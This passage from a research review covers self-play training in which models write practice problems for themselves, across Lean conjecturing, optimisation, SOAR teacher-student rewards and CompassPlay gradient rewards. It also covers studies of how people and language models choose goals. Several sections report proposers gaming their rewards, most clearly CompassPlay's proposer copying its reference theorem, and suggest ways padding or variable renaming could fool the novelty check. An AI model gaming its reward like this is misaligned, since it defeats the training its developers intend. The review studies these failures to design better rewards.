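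*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out that earlier provers had similar trouble. *STP* (2025) trained its conjecturer on statements the prover could barely prove, and needed filters to remove inelegant ones. The agent in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) started from axioms alone and tended to write longer conjectures instead of deeper ones.

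Chen and Li also explain why the number of theorems a prover can prove is a poor measure of what it has learned. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover of a given type would have almost the same success rate on both. If the network is well connected, and under some assumptions about how provers generalise, a conjecturer that moves randomly from theorem to theorem makes the number of theorems the prover can prove grow exponentially. But these theorems could all be closely related, such as ever more complicated arithmetic problems.

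They propose counting every theorem within τ links of one that the prover can prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but the first prover's are all in one cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second gets a higher count. By this measure, a thousand "or" chains built from the same few facts would probably add little. The proposal is theoretical, and applying it requires a good way to estimate which theorems are close to each other.

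### What each part contributed

To compare versions of the system, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the starting share, C_mid sets the curve's midpoint, and B sets its steepness. The curve approaches the ceiling A as the number of attempts grows without limit.

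| Version | Conjecturer sees unsolved targets | Conjecturer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | yes | yes | yes | ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | yes | yes | no | ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | below "no guide", above ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No targets in the prompt | no | yes | no | no better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

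The full system's ceiling was about 7 percent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing the guide lowered the ceiling by only 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems, which is close to the uncertainty in the fits. When the researchers refitted the full system's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 percent. If both ceilings are uncertain by 1.1 points, their difference is uncertain by about 1.6 points. Dropping the last 30 percent of the run also lowered the full system's ceiling by 1.6 percent. These checks don't include the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

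There is still some reason to think the guide helps. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, and because the "or" chains appeared late, a longer run might have widened the gap.

The unsolved targets seem to matter more than the guide. The version without targets in the prompt also had no guide, so the fair comparison is with the version that lacked only the guide. That version clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning, and removing the targets as well eliminated the whole advantage. The conjecturer still wrote many theorems that were hard for the solver, but practising them didn't help with the targets. Bailey and colleagues didn't test whether a guide that judges only clarity might make more difference in a system without targets.

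*GASP* applies the same idea to programming problems. It bases self-play on difficult real questions because a problem can be hard without being informative. *CompassPlay* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from mathematics. It used the same prover and 3,323 targets, but showed the conjecturer theorems that the solver had already proved. With a reward based only on difficulty, the solver proved 2,010 targets in 150 rounds. This is hardly more than the 1,977 that Bailey and colleagues reached with ordinary reinforcement learning, although the two set-ups differ in other ways. When the reward was instead based on the solver's gradients, the conjecturer learned to copy the theorems it saw.

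The frozen conjecturer kept generating the same range of theorems. As the solver learned to prove them, fewer and fewer were hard enough to train on, and eventually the system was doing little more than ordinary reinforcement learning. It did worse than the system whose conjecturer drifted into "or" chains, so in this experiment running out of useful problems hurt performance more than producing many useless ones.

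The timing of usable conjectures also suggests that they helped the solver prove their targets. For the last 300 targets that the full system proved, the conjecturer produced usable conjectures increasingly often in the period leading up to the proof. But the solver was improving at everything during this time, which would make both conjectures and targets easier to prove, so this doesn't show that the conjectures led to the proofs.

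In its most striking result, the full system had solved more targets after 6.3 million attempts than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The comparison favours the system's smaller model, which had trained on these theorems and made over a thousand attempts at each unsolved one, while the large model had four attempts at each theorem.

### A rubric written after the failures

People did much of the guiding in Bailey and colleagues' system, though the researchers describe it as one in which the language model guides itself. Before the main experiments, they did a long test run, read the conjectures to find flaws, and told the guide to mark down conjectures with those flaws. The rubric gives a zero to conjectures with unrelated "or" clauses, which are the failure that appears without the guide. The low share of "or" conclusions in the full system therefore mainly shows that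 the conjecturer learned to follow the rubric. A simple program that counts "or" clauses might have achieved much of this, though it couldn't judge whether the clauses were relevant.

The guide, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, was so specialised in Lean that its marks were in the right format only 55 percent of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, which raised this to over 99 percent.

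OMNI left open whether a language model's judgement stays reliable when a task generator trains to satisfy it, and this experiment addresses that question. The conjecturer trained for about 200 rounds on a reward that included the guide's marks. Those marks were high from the start and stayed high, while the conjectures remained close to the targets in length and form. The conjecturer found no way to exploit the guide that these measures would detect. This is encouraging, but the researchers had already corrected the weaknesses that their test run exposed.

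The guide stays fixed during training. Bailey and colleagues think a fixed guide is enough to prevent the collapse they saw, but probably not enough for the hardest theorems, because what makes an intermediate step useful will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to give high scores to conjectures that are soon followed by a proof of the target.

### When all eight attempts end the same way

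A conjecture earns a reward only if the solver proves it in some attempts but not others. Lean always gives the same result for a given proof, so the mixed results must come from variation among the solver's attempts, which entropy measures.

If the solver has an even chance of proving a conjecture and its attempts are independent, all eight will succeed or all eight will fail less than 1 percent of the time. But if the solver has become nearly deterministic, it writes almost the same proof every time, so the attempts succeed or fail together. The success rate is then 0 or 1, and R_solve is zero either way. The conjecturer gets no reward even for a theorem that would have been ideal practice, so it can't learn what to write.

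This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. The solver's entropy fell quickly, and most success rates moved to 0 or 1. Even with the guide and the unsolved targets, the system reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without conjectures.

The method used in the main runs trains only on theorems that the solver proves at most half the time, so it stops reinforcing proofs that already work reliably. Under this method, entropy stayed stable with conjectures and still fell without them, though more slowly. Bailey and colleagues suggest that each role helps the other, because new conjectures keep the solver's attempts varied, and varied attempts produce a reward for the conjecturer. They expect CISPO to need an extra term that preserves entropy to work in such a system.

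### Rewarding a problem's structure

Another way to discourage artificial complexity is to measure the problem directly. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* for optimisation problems, such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make when materials and labour are limited. In their system, OPT-Zero, the proposer writes a mathematical formulation, a program that solves it, and a story that describes it in words. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, computes the correct answer from the formulation. The solver sees only the story and must reconstruct the formulation and write its own program.

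The proposer's reward is

R = R_valid × R_correct × R_struct

R_valid is 1 if Gurobi finds an optimal solution and 0 otherwise. R_correct is 1 if the proposer's program gives the same answer as Gurobi and 0.3 if it doesn't. R_struct ranges from 0.2 to 1 and combines five measurements: the number of variables in use, the number of distinct constraints, the average number of variables per constraint, the share of variables that appear in several constraints, and how far shared variables link the constraints.

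The two counts have targets. If x is the number of variables or constraints and x̄ is its target, the score is

φ(x, x̄) = x/x̄ if x ≤ x̄, and exp(−0.1(x/x̄ − 1)²) if x > x̄

A problem with twice the target number of variables scores 0.90 on that measurement, and one with three times the target scores 0.67. The proposer therefore gains nothing on these measurements by making a problem larger than the target, and repeated constraints lower its score. After each round, the system moves the targets towards the typical size of the problems the solver gets right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Success rates still influence the reward, but the proposer can't raise its reward for a particular problem by making the solver fail.

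After 15 rounds, the average score of a model with 8 billion parameters had risen from 56.2 to 81.6 percent across six benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version in which the proposer was trained to favor problems with success rates between 25 and 75 percent. The version with the structural reward scored higher on all six benchmarks, with 58.6 percent compared with 29.7 on the benchmark of complex linear problems.

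This is weak evidence against rewards based on success rate, because the two versions also used different training algorithms. The structural version learned from rewards during training, while the other learned from pairs of preferred and rejected problems that the researchers had prepared in advance. The latter averaged about 70 percent across the benchmarks, less than the 75.1 percent the system reached when the proposer didn't train at all, so the training method may have been at fault. A cleaner comparison kept the structural version's algorithm but replaced its reward with a simple one for correct problems. The average fell to 76.7 percent, so measuring structure seems to help.

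The structural reward has another gap, because Gurobi checks the formulation but not the story. If the story omits a number, the solver can't reconstruct the problem, but the proposer can still earn the full reward. The solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7 percent of the problems that Gurobi had verified. Some of these were presumably just hard, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how many had faulty stories. The system discards all the problems that the solver failed eight times before it trains the solver, so they use computing time but don't enter the training data.

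## Rewarding the problem writer for the learner's measured progress

The proposers in the Lean and optimisation systems earned rewards for features of a problem, such as how often the solver succeeded or how clear the statement was. A more direct approach is to train a learner on the problems and measure whether it improves. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this with SOAR, a system that applies the idea of learning progress to language models. The robot-arm system measured progress on the goals it was practising, whereas SOAR measures progress on a separate set of real problems.

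This change addresses the objection that an agent can keep making real progress on pointless goals, such as the endless silverware arrangements in OMNI. SOAR gives no reward for such exercises unless they also help with the real problems, but someone has to supply those problems and their correct answers.

### Ten steps of practice, then a test

SOAR is meant for problems that a model never solves and so can't learn from directly. Sundaram and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, 128 attempts at each problem in MATH and HARP, two collections of competition mathematics. They kept only the problems it failed every time, 719 from MATH and 1,428 from HARP, and used half for training and half for testing.

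One copy of the model is the teacher and another is the student. In each round, the teacher writes four sets of 64 questions with answers. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten steps, then attempt 64 of the hard training problems. The reward for set k is

R(X_k) = Acc(θ′_k, Q) − Acc(θ, Q)

Here X_k is the set of questions, Q is the sample of hard problems, and Acc is the share answered correctly. The student is θ before training on the set and θ′_k afterwards. SOAR averages the result over the four copies and gives the same reward to all 64 questions in the set. It then discards the trained copies and starts the next round from the original student.

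Suppose the student solves 1 of the 64 hard problems before training, and the four trained copies solve 1, 2, 2 and 3. The copies average 2, so the reward is 2/64 − 1/64, or about 0.016. A set of trivial, impossible or purely random questions should get a reward of about zero, because the student learns nothing useful from it. Chance errors average out, as with signed learning progress.

If the student always returned to its starting point, the teacher would only learn to teach a beginner. SOAR therefore makes a trained student the new starting point when the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, which is less than one extra problem in 64. It chooses the copy with the median result among those trained on the question set with the highest reward, and it saves that set's questions.

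The reward drops after a promotion because the new student has already learned what it can from those questions. In one HARP run, the reward rose steadily from round 18 to a promotion at round 27, then fell, and the next steady rise began only at round 80. No run had more than four promotions.

The teacher never sees the hard problems. Its prompt contains a list of topics, such as algebra and geometry, and an instruction to write an original problem that takes at least two or three steps. When Sundaram and colleagues included sample questions in early tests, the teacher often copied them. A teacher that saw the test problems might also give away their answers instead of teaching. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutoring models with a reward for how much a simulated student learns, found that this reward favours teaching over giving away answers only if the designers measure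 learning in the right way.

### Compared with teachers rewarded for difficulty

Sundaram and colleagues also trained three teachers with the difficulty reward from Absolute Zero. The reward is 1 − p, where p is the student's success rate, or zero if the student never succeeds. They describe it as favouring moderate difficulty, although it is highest for questions on which the student rarely succeeds. Their setup has no interpreter to check answers, so an attempt counts as a success if it matches the teacher's own answer.

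They then trained new students on the hard problems together with questions from each source. The table gives the average pass@32, the share of test problems that a student solves at least once in 32 attempts. It also gives the Vendi score, which measures the variety of a set of 128 questions, and the share of questions whose answers Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged correct.

| Extra questions | pass@32, MATH | pass@32, HARP | Vendi score | Correct answers |
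|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.2% | | |
| From the untrained teacher | plotted only | plotted only | 34.9 | 23.2% |
| From difficulty teachers | 14.1% | 9.6% | 10.8 | 55.5% |
| From SOAR teachers | 19.1% | 11.2% | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 36.5% |
| Saved at SOAR promotions | 18.9% | 12.3% | 28.3 | 32.8% |
| 128 real MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | | |

Even the original model solves 7.5 percent of the MATH test problems within 32 attempts, although it had failed each of them 128 times. Sundaram and colleagues explain that the model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed 128 times. If it solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average, it has a 73 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row and an 8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 32.

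The saved questions roughly doubled pass@32 on MATH, compared with training on the hard problems alone, and raised it by half on HARP. A lucky streak could trigger a promotion, but these gains came from new students, so the questions themselves must have helped. Students that trained only on hard MATH problems did not match the gain on MATH even with four times as many attempts per problem, reaching 12.4 percent. Even with the saved questions, students solved only 1.7 percent of the MATH test problems on a single attempt.

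The evidence that progress is a better reward than difficulty is weaker. On MATH, SOAR's teachers were ahead by 5 points, but results for the difficulty teachers had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. One of the three difficulty teachers wrote questions that led to little or no progress on MATH, HARP or a third collection, OlympiadBench. The other two did well, so that one failure probably explains much of the average gap. The four SOAR teachers for each collection gave much more consistent results. On OlympiadBench, which no teacher had trained on, SOAR teachers from the MATH runs did no better than the difficulty teachers (9.0 and 9.1 percent).

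The untrained teacher's questions sometimes worked about as well as those from the SOAR teachers, but less reliably. Training therefore seems to have made the teacher more consistent at writing useful questions, which it could already do some of the time. It didn't make the teacher better at solving the hard problems itself.

### Why the questions stayed varied

The difference in diversity is much larger than the uncertainty in the Vendi scores. The difficulty teachers lost about 70 percent of the untrained model's diversity, and their questions became less varied as their reward rose.

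This may be because the two rewards treat repetition differently. The difficulty reward scores each question separately, so repetition doesn't lower the teacher's reward. SOAR's reward depends on what the student learns from the whole set, and the 64th version of a question probably teaches it very little.

SOAR's teachers might also have kept their variety because they changed less. Their reward was small and noisy, whereas the difficulty reward climbed smoothly. Even so, their share of ambiguous questions fell from 42 percent before training to 21 percent afterwards, and their share of well-posed questions rose from 54 to 70 percent.

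### Most of the answers were wrong

Only 32.8 percent of the questions saved at promotions had fully correct answers, although 64.6 percent were well posed. In *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, a talk about the project, Sundaram showed one question that asks for x in the "equation" f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1). The teacher's answer was 2, but the question doesn't give enough information to find x.

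This seems to conflict with the Python experiments by Pu and colleagues, in which removing the filter on self-written tasks ruined the solver. But SOAR does check for errors later. If wrong answers make a student worse at the real problems, the set earns a negative reward and SOAR discards that student. Damage also has little time to build up in ten steps, whereas the solvers rewarded for agreement in the Python experiments took about 200 steps to collapse.

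A wrong answer may also do little harm within those ten steps. If the student never gives the teacher's wrong answer, no attempt earns the reward for a match, and the question mostly wastes practice. A wrong answer does more damage if the student sometimes makes the same mistake, because training then reinforces it. In a set of 64 questions, about 21 would have correct answers, and the student may learn mainly from those.

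The difficulty teachers' answers were more often correct, probably for a similar reason. These teachers get no reward for a question if the student never matches the answer, so most wrong answers go unrewarded. Their students still did worse on average, and Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied, coherent questions matter more than correct answers for a model that is stuck.

The experiment doesn't establish how much correct answers matter, because the two groups of questions differed in variety as well as accuracy. A cleaner test would correct the answers to the saved questions and train new students on the original and corrected versions. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some earlier evidence for learning from wrong answers came from datasets that also contained correct ones. After they fixed this, models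 trained on truly wrong answers did 8 to 10 percent worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports more optimistic results, which fit the prediction that errors mainly slow learning if the reward is still informative overall. Both papers' results are compatible with those of SOAR, whose questions were better than no extra questions but mostly fell short of real ones on MATH.

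### Comparing gradients instead of retraining

SOAR's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each round requires 16 short training runs. A full run of up to 200 rounds took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end GPUs, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model with only 3 billion parameters. Sundaram mentions newer results that show the same trends at 8 billion parameters but gives no figures.

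*CompassPlay* estimates progress without training a separate student. It uses gradients, which describe how a model's error on an example would change if each of its weights changed slightly. When training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on one problem, it should also reduce the error on another problem whose gradient points in a similar direction.

Let g be the gradient for a proposed task with a verified solution, and let g_ref be the average gradient for a set of reference problems. A small step of size η on the task reduces the reference error by approximately

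η⟨g, g_ref⟩

where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

r = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Dividing by the gradients' lengths stops the proposer from getting a higher reward by writing tasks with large gradients. Suppose a model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 but a cosine of 0.6, while one with gradient (0.8, 0.6) has an inner product of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.8. The second task has the higher cosine because its gradient is closer in direction to the reference. In one pair of runs, using the cosine instead of the inner product gave scores 2.3 points higher on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics.

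This reward can distinguish between tasks of equal difficulty. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which trains coding agents with a similar reward, argues that many self-written software tasks are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as needing specialist knowledge that the benchmarks don't test. CompassPlay still filters tasks by difficulty, since a task is eligible only if the solver gets it right in some attempts and wrong in others.

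The coding experiment used Absolute Zero's system with a 7-billion-parameter model and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference was a fixed set of 32 MATH problems with written solutions, which the proposer never saw. The table shows average accuracy over the last quarter of training. The two versions that train the proposer had three runs each, and the version that trains only the solver had a single run.

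| Version | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% | |
| Only the solver trains | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
| Difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| Gradient reward | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding result is more convincing, because the standard deviation between CompassPlay's runs was only 0.2 points on coding but 2.9 on mathematics. Some of the advantage came from extra computing time. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. It also had 32 solved mathematics problems to guide it, which the difficulty reward didn't use.

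CompassPlay did far better than the paper's own version of SOAR, which finished below the untrained model in both subjects. This is poor evidence against SOAR, because that version ran only once, for 20 rounds, and departed from the original method in five ways. The difference in compute is more informative. The 20 rounds took 109 GPU-hours, so each round used about 11 times as much GPU time as a CompassPlay step.

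### How many reference problems are enough?

A gradient is a useful guide only if the reference problems represent what the solver should learn. In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with an earlier reward of the same kind. Their proposer reads textbook passages and writes questions with answers. Its reward depends on whether training on a question would move the solver in the direction that improves its results on a set of science questions.

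A 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 33.2 percent across the benchmarks when the proposer wasn't trained. Training the proposer with 100 or 200 reference questions lowered the average to 32.1 and 32.4 percent, respectively. Training helped only with larger reference sets, and even 800 questions raised the average to just 33.5 percent. These differences are small, but they suggest that training the proposer in a badly estimated direction can be worse than not training it.

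For CompassPlay, 32 reference problems were enough, possibly because it calculates the reference gradient from written solutions. Chen and colleagues estimate theirs from the solver's own right and wrong attempts, which is noisier. CompassPlay also got worse results when it used gradients based on attempts, even with 128 reference problems.

Keeping the reference problems out of the training data also matters. A solver that Chen and colleagues trained directly on their 800 reference questions scored 86.5 percent on those questions but only 38.4 percent on others from the same source. The solver trained on the proposer's questions scored 41.9 percent on the reference questions and 39.2 percent on the others, so it hadn't memorised the reference set.

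### The proposer copies its reference

In CompassPlay's Lean experiment, the reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the theorem given in the proposer's prompt, because the experiment had no outside set of proofs to use. The proposer could get a very high reward by repeating that theorem, since the same statement with the same proof has the same gradient, and so a cosine of 1 with the reference.

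The proposer learned to copy the theorem in its prompt. CompassPlay measured the overlap between two statements as the number of distinct words and symbols they share divided by the number that appear in either. With the gradient reward, 96 percent of eligible conjectures had an overlap above 0.8 with the prompt's theorem by round 75. At round 39, 77.5 percent of the gradient-rewarded conjectures were identical to the original theorem apart from names and spacing. With a difficulty reward, the share of eligible conjectures with an overlap above 0.8 fell below 1 percent by round 40.

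These conjectures are degenerate goals, but they did surprisingly little harm. Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the solver had proved about 3 more targets than with the difficulty reward, probably because it also kept attempting every unsolved target directly.

The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor:

r = cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J)

An exact copy now earns zero. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 earns 0.095, while a more original conjecture with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.28. The copying rate stayed below 0.5 percent from round 60 to round 150.

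The solver also reached the difficulty version's final total of proved targets in 93 rounds instead of 150, using 40 percent fewer GPU-hours. By round 150 it had proved only 21 more, so the benefit was mainly speed. Compared with the difficulty reward, the solver averaged about 8 fewer proved targets between rounds 15 and 115 when the proposer earned only the novelty factor, and about 14 more when the proposer earned the combined reward. Each version ran only once, and differences this small could be due to chance.

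The novelty factor didn't cause a visible new failure, but a proposer could exploit its weaknesses. It compares words rather than mathematics, so renaming variables can hide a copy. At round 40, only 1.5 percent of conjectures had an overlap above 0.8 in their original wording, but 4.5 percent were near-copies after the researchers standardised the variable names. The difficulty version showed a similar gap, with 0.5 and 2.5 percent, even though its proposer earned no reward for hiding copies. This suggests that the proposer with the novelty factor wasn't exploiting the weakness at that point, but the check covered only one round.

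The proposer could also raise its score by padding a copied theorem. If the theorem contains 20 distinct words and symbols, the proposer could add an irrelevant clause with 20 new ones. The overlap would fall to 0.5, and if the cosine stayed at 0.9, the conjecture would earn 0.45, more than the original conjecture in the example above. A check for copying wouldn't detect this, and the solver could end up practising the kind of convoluted theorem that Bailey and colleagues needed a guide to prevent. The factor also compares each conjecture only with the theorem in its prompt, so it wouldn't stop the proposer from writing nearly the same new conjecture every time.

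## What people and language models choose when no goal is assigned

Every agent described so far chose its goals by a rule that somebody had written down. People and language models that are free to do anything have no written rule, so researchers have to infer from their choices what kind of rule would have produced them. Experiments on these choices also test whether an agent can fixate on a poor goal without a badly designed formula.

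### People and an activity nobody can learn

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, only one visible feature varied, and it determined the food. In the next, two features varied but only one mattered, and in the third, the food depended on both. In the fourth, the game picked the food at random every time, so players could do no better than chance.

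After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, everyone made 250 more on whichever families they liked. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families for an upcoming test. They told the other group to choose freely. The table shows how each group divided its guesses among the families.

| Family | Told to learn for a test | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
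| One feature, plus an irrelevant one | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people who were trying to learn spent about 92 of their 250 guesses on the unlearnable family. The free group spent about 59 on it, slightly fewer than an even split, and favoured the easiest family instead. The first group still learned more overall, with 88 of 196 people mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 of 186 in the free group. Spending too much time on easy families apparently hindered learning at least as much as spending too much time on the unlearnable one.

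Ten and colleagues then looked for the scoring formula that best matched each person's choices:

U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

PC is the person's success rate over the last 15 guesses on a family, and LP is the learning progress between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. The weights w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person. The two terms together fitted the choices better than either alone for 71 percent of the test group and 74 percent of the free group.

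The instructions changed the weight on success but not the weight on progress. On average, the test group had a negative weight on success (−0.23 on a normalised scale), which means that people sought out families they did badly on. The free group had a positive weight (0.26). The average weight on progress was small in both groups, at 0.06 and 0.08.

A preference for low success leads people to the same mistake as the 1−p rule does machines. Ten and colleagues compared people who mostly chose by low success with people who mostly chose by progress. Both groups liked hard families, but after about 80 guesses the first group increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one. Only 35 percent of that group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64 percent of those who followed progress. The researchers grouped people by their choices, not at random, so some of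 the gap may arise because people who learn quickly have more progress to follow.

In other experiments, people also responded to progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), people could move between environments with noisy but learnable patterns. They tended to stay where they were making more progress, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), the same was true of 102 four-year-olds looking for hidden characters in a touchscreen game.

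### Progress before the first success

Learning progress in this sense stays at zero until the first success, so the robot arm could not distinguish a possible goal it had never reached from an impossible one. People don't always have this problem. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a combination lock. Each wrong combination leaves the success rate at zero but rules out one possibility. They call this latent learning progress, meaning progress a learner can infer from what it knows about the task before its performance changes.

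To test whether people use it, they designed a game in which 175 students brewed potions. Each of the six potions had a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a set order. Players chose from four ingredients and could use each only once per attempt, so a two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion had 24. After 12 compulsory attempts, players had 144 attempts at potions of their choice. The game showed only whether each attempt had worked.

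Molinaro and colleagues measured latent progress by how much of the search remained:

LLP = 1 − (different recipes tried) / (possible recipes), or 0 once the player has found the recipe

Suppose a player has tried nine of the 12 recipes for a potion, all wrong. The success rate and ordinary learning progress are both zero, as they would be for an impossible potion. But LLP has fallen from 1 to 0.25, and the next new recipe has a one in three chance of being right. A player who prefers potions with a low LLP will therefore keep trying recipes for this potion. A solved potion has an LLP of zero, so the full model also includes the success rate, and a player who prefers low success will move on to an unsolved potion.

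This combination of success rate and latent progress best explained the choices of about 63 percent of the players. A version that also favoured potions with related recipes best explained another 22 percent, while success rate combined with ordinary learning progress best explained only 12 percent. The game was designed to separate the two kinds of progress, so these shares may not hold for other tasks.

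Latent progress can also come from work on a different goal. The recipe for one four-ingredient potion joined the recipes for two smaller ones. Players took an average of 16.7 attempts to learn it, compared with 22.1 for an equally long recipe with no such connection.

An artificial agent with this measure would have a reason to persist at a goal it had never reached, whereas most of the earlier systems relied on occasional random choices. It would also have a reason to stop if a potion were impossible, because 12 different failures would prove that, although the goal would score highest just before the twelfth.

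But the measure only works if the agent can list the possible solutions and each failure rules one out. An agent controlling a robot arm can't list every possible movement. If the outcome depends on chance, as in a coin toss, a failed attempt rules out nothing. An agent that counted its failures as progress would wrongly conclude that it was getting closer to controlling the outcome. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is specific to the game and that a general definition is still missing.

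The players probably kept far from complete records of what they had tried. Someone who never repeated a wrong recipe would find a two-ingredient recipe in 6.5 attempts on average. Players took about 13 attempts to learn a two-ingredient potion that no other recipe helped with, which is close to what guessing with repeats would take.

A few people did fixate on goals they had already mastered. One group of eight kept brewing the same few potions and succeeded in 67 percent of their free attempts. When they had to brew every potion in the final test, they succeeded only 46 percent of the time.

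### Language models play the potion game

Some language models normally did what eight of the 175 people had done. For *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro and a new team turned the game into text and gave it to five models, 50 times each. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Centaur, was further trained on the results of psychology experiments to imitate people. Each model was given the full record of its earlier attempts. Neither the people nor the models were told about the final test in advance.

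| Player | Easy potions chosen | Same potion as last time | Success in free play | Success in surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Centaur | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Four of the six potions were easy, with two ingredients, so a player choosing at random would pick an easy potion 67 percent of the time. People did so slightly less often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one easy recipe and repeated it, so they succeeded more often than people did in free play but much less often in the test. GPT-5 scored 0.22 in the test, the same as the average for a player who knew one easy recipe and guessed the rest.

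GPT-5 and Qwen3 hadn't been trained to maximise success in the game, but they behaved like the agent whose selection rule rewards only success. The prompt may have encouraged this. It described a game about creating potions and reported whether each attempt had worked. Its record of past attempts labelled the free ones "Learning", but it included no instruction to learn the recipes. Given that description, making the same potion 144 times is a reasonable way to play. Still, most of the people tried to learn the recipes, although nobody had told them to either, or rewarded them for it.

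Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to choose whichever potion was first on the list and stay with it, but in at least half of its runs it never succeeded in free play. A player who tried a new recipe every time would solve any potion within 24 attempts, so the model must have repeated recipes that had already failed. Persisting without success makes sense only if each attempt narrows the search, and repeating a failed recipe doesn't. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game, the model tested more possibilities in order and its success rate rose to 0.45. It still fixated, repeating its previous goal 96 percent of the time.

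Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fixated in a second game, in which players filled nets with one kind of sea animal and could switch to another kind by giving up their current catch. People tend to switch later than they should. The model switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It moved between potions about as often as people did, learned nearly all the recipes and sometimes cycled through all six to practise them, as many people do. But its runs were more alike than people's, so even this model was a poor substitute for a varied group of people.

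Asking the models to reason step by step helped only a little. GPT-5 then succeeded in 99 percent of its free attempts, but it repeated its previous potion more often, and its test score rose to 0.32. Qwen3 repeated its previous potion less often, 69 percent of the time, and scored 0.38.

Newer models have since superseded all four general-purpose models, so the scores don't describe what current ones would do. The researchers also tested a later model, GPT-5.4, which has since been superseded too. It played the original game through a web browser, as people had. It repeated its previous potion 84 percent of the time, chose easy potions 93 percent of the time and scored 0.18 in the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated both the potion and the recipe after the recipe had failed. These results show that the tendency to repeat wasn't limited to the text version of the game. They don't show that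 GPT-5.4 was worse at choosing goals than GPT-5, because difficulty with the visual interface could explain some of its failures.

These results are a reason for caution about systems like OMNI, which rely on a language model to judge what is interesting. However, choosing a potion to brew differs from judging tasks for another agent.

### Left alone with a notebook

The potion game offers only six goals, but Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave language models no list of goals. Szeider's prompt to each agent included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. It worked in ten cycles, and what it wrote at the end of one cycle became the starting point of the next. Szeider ran six models three times each.

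The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and carried it through several cycles. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it theorised about its own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 theorised about itself in all three of its runs. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design. He used settings that make a model's output nearly deterministic, which probably made runs of the same model more alike.

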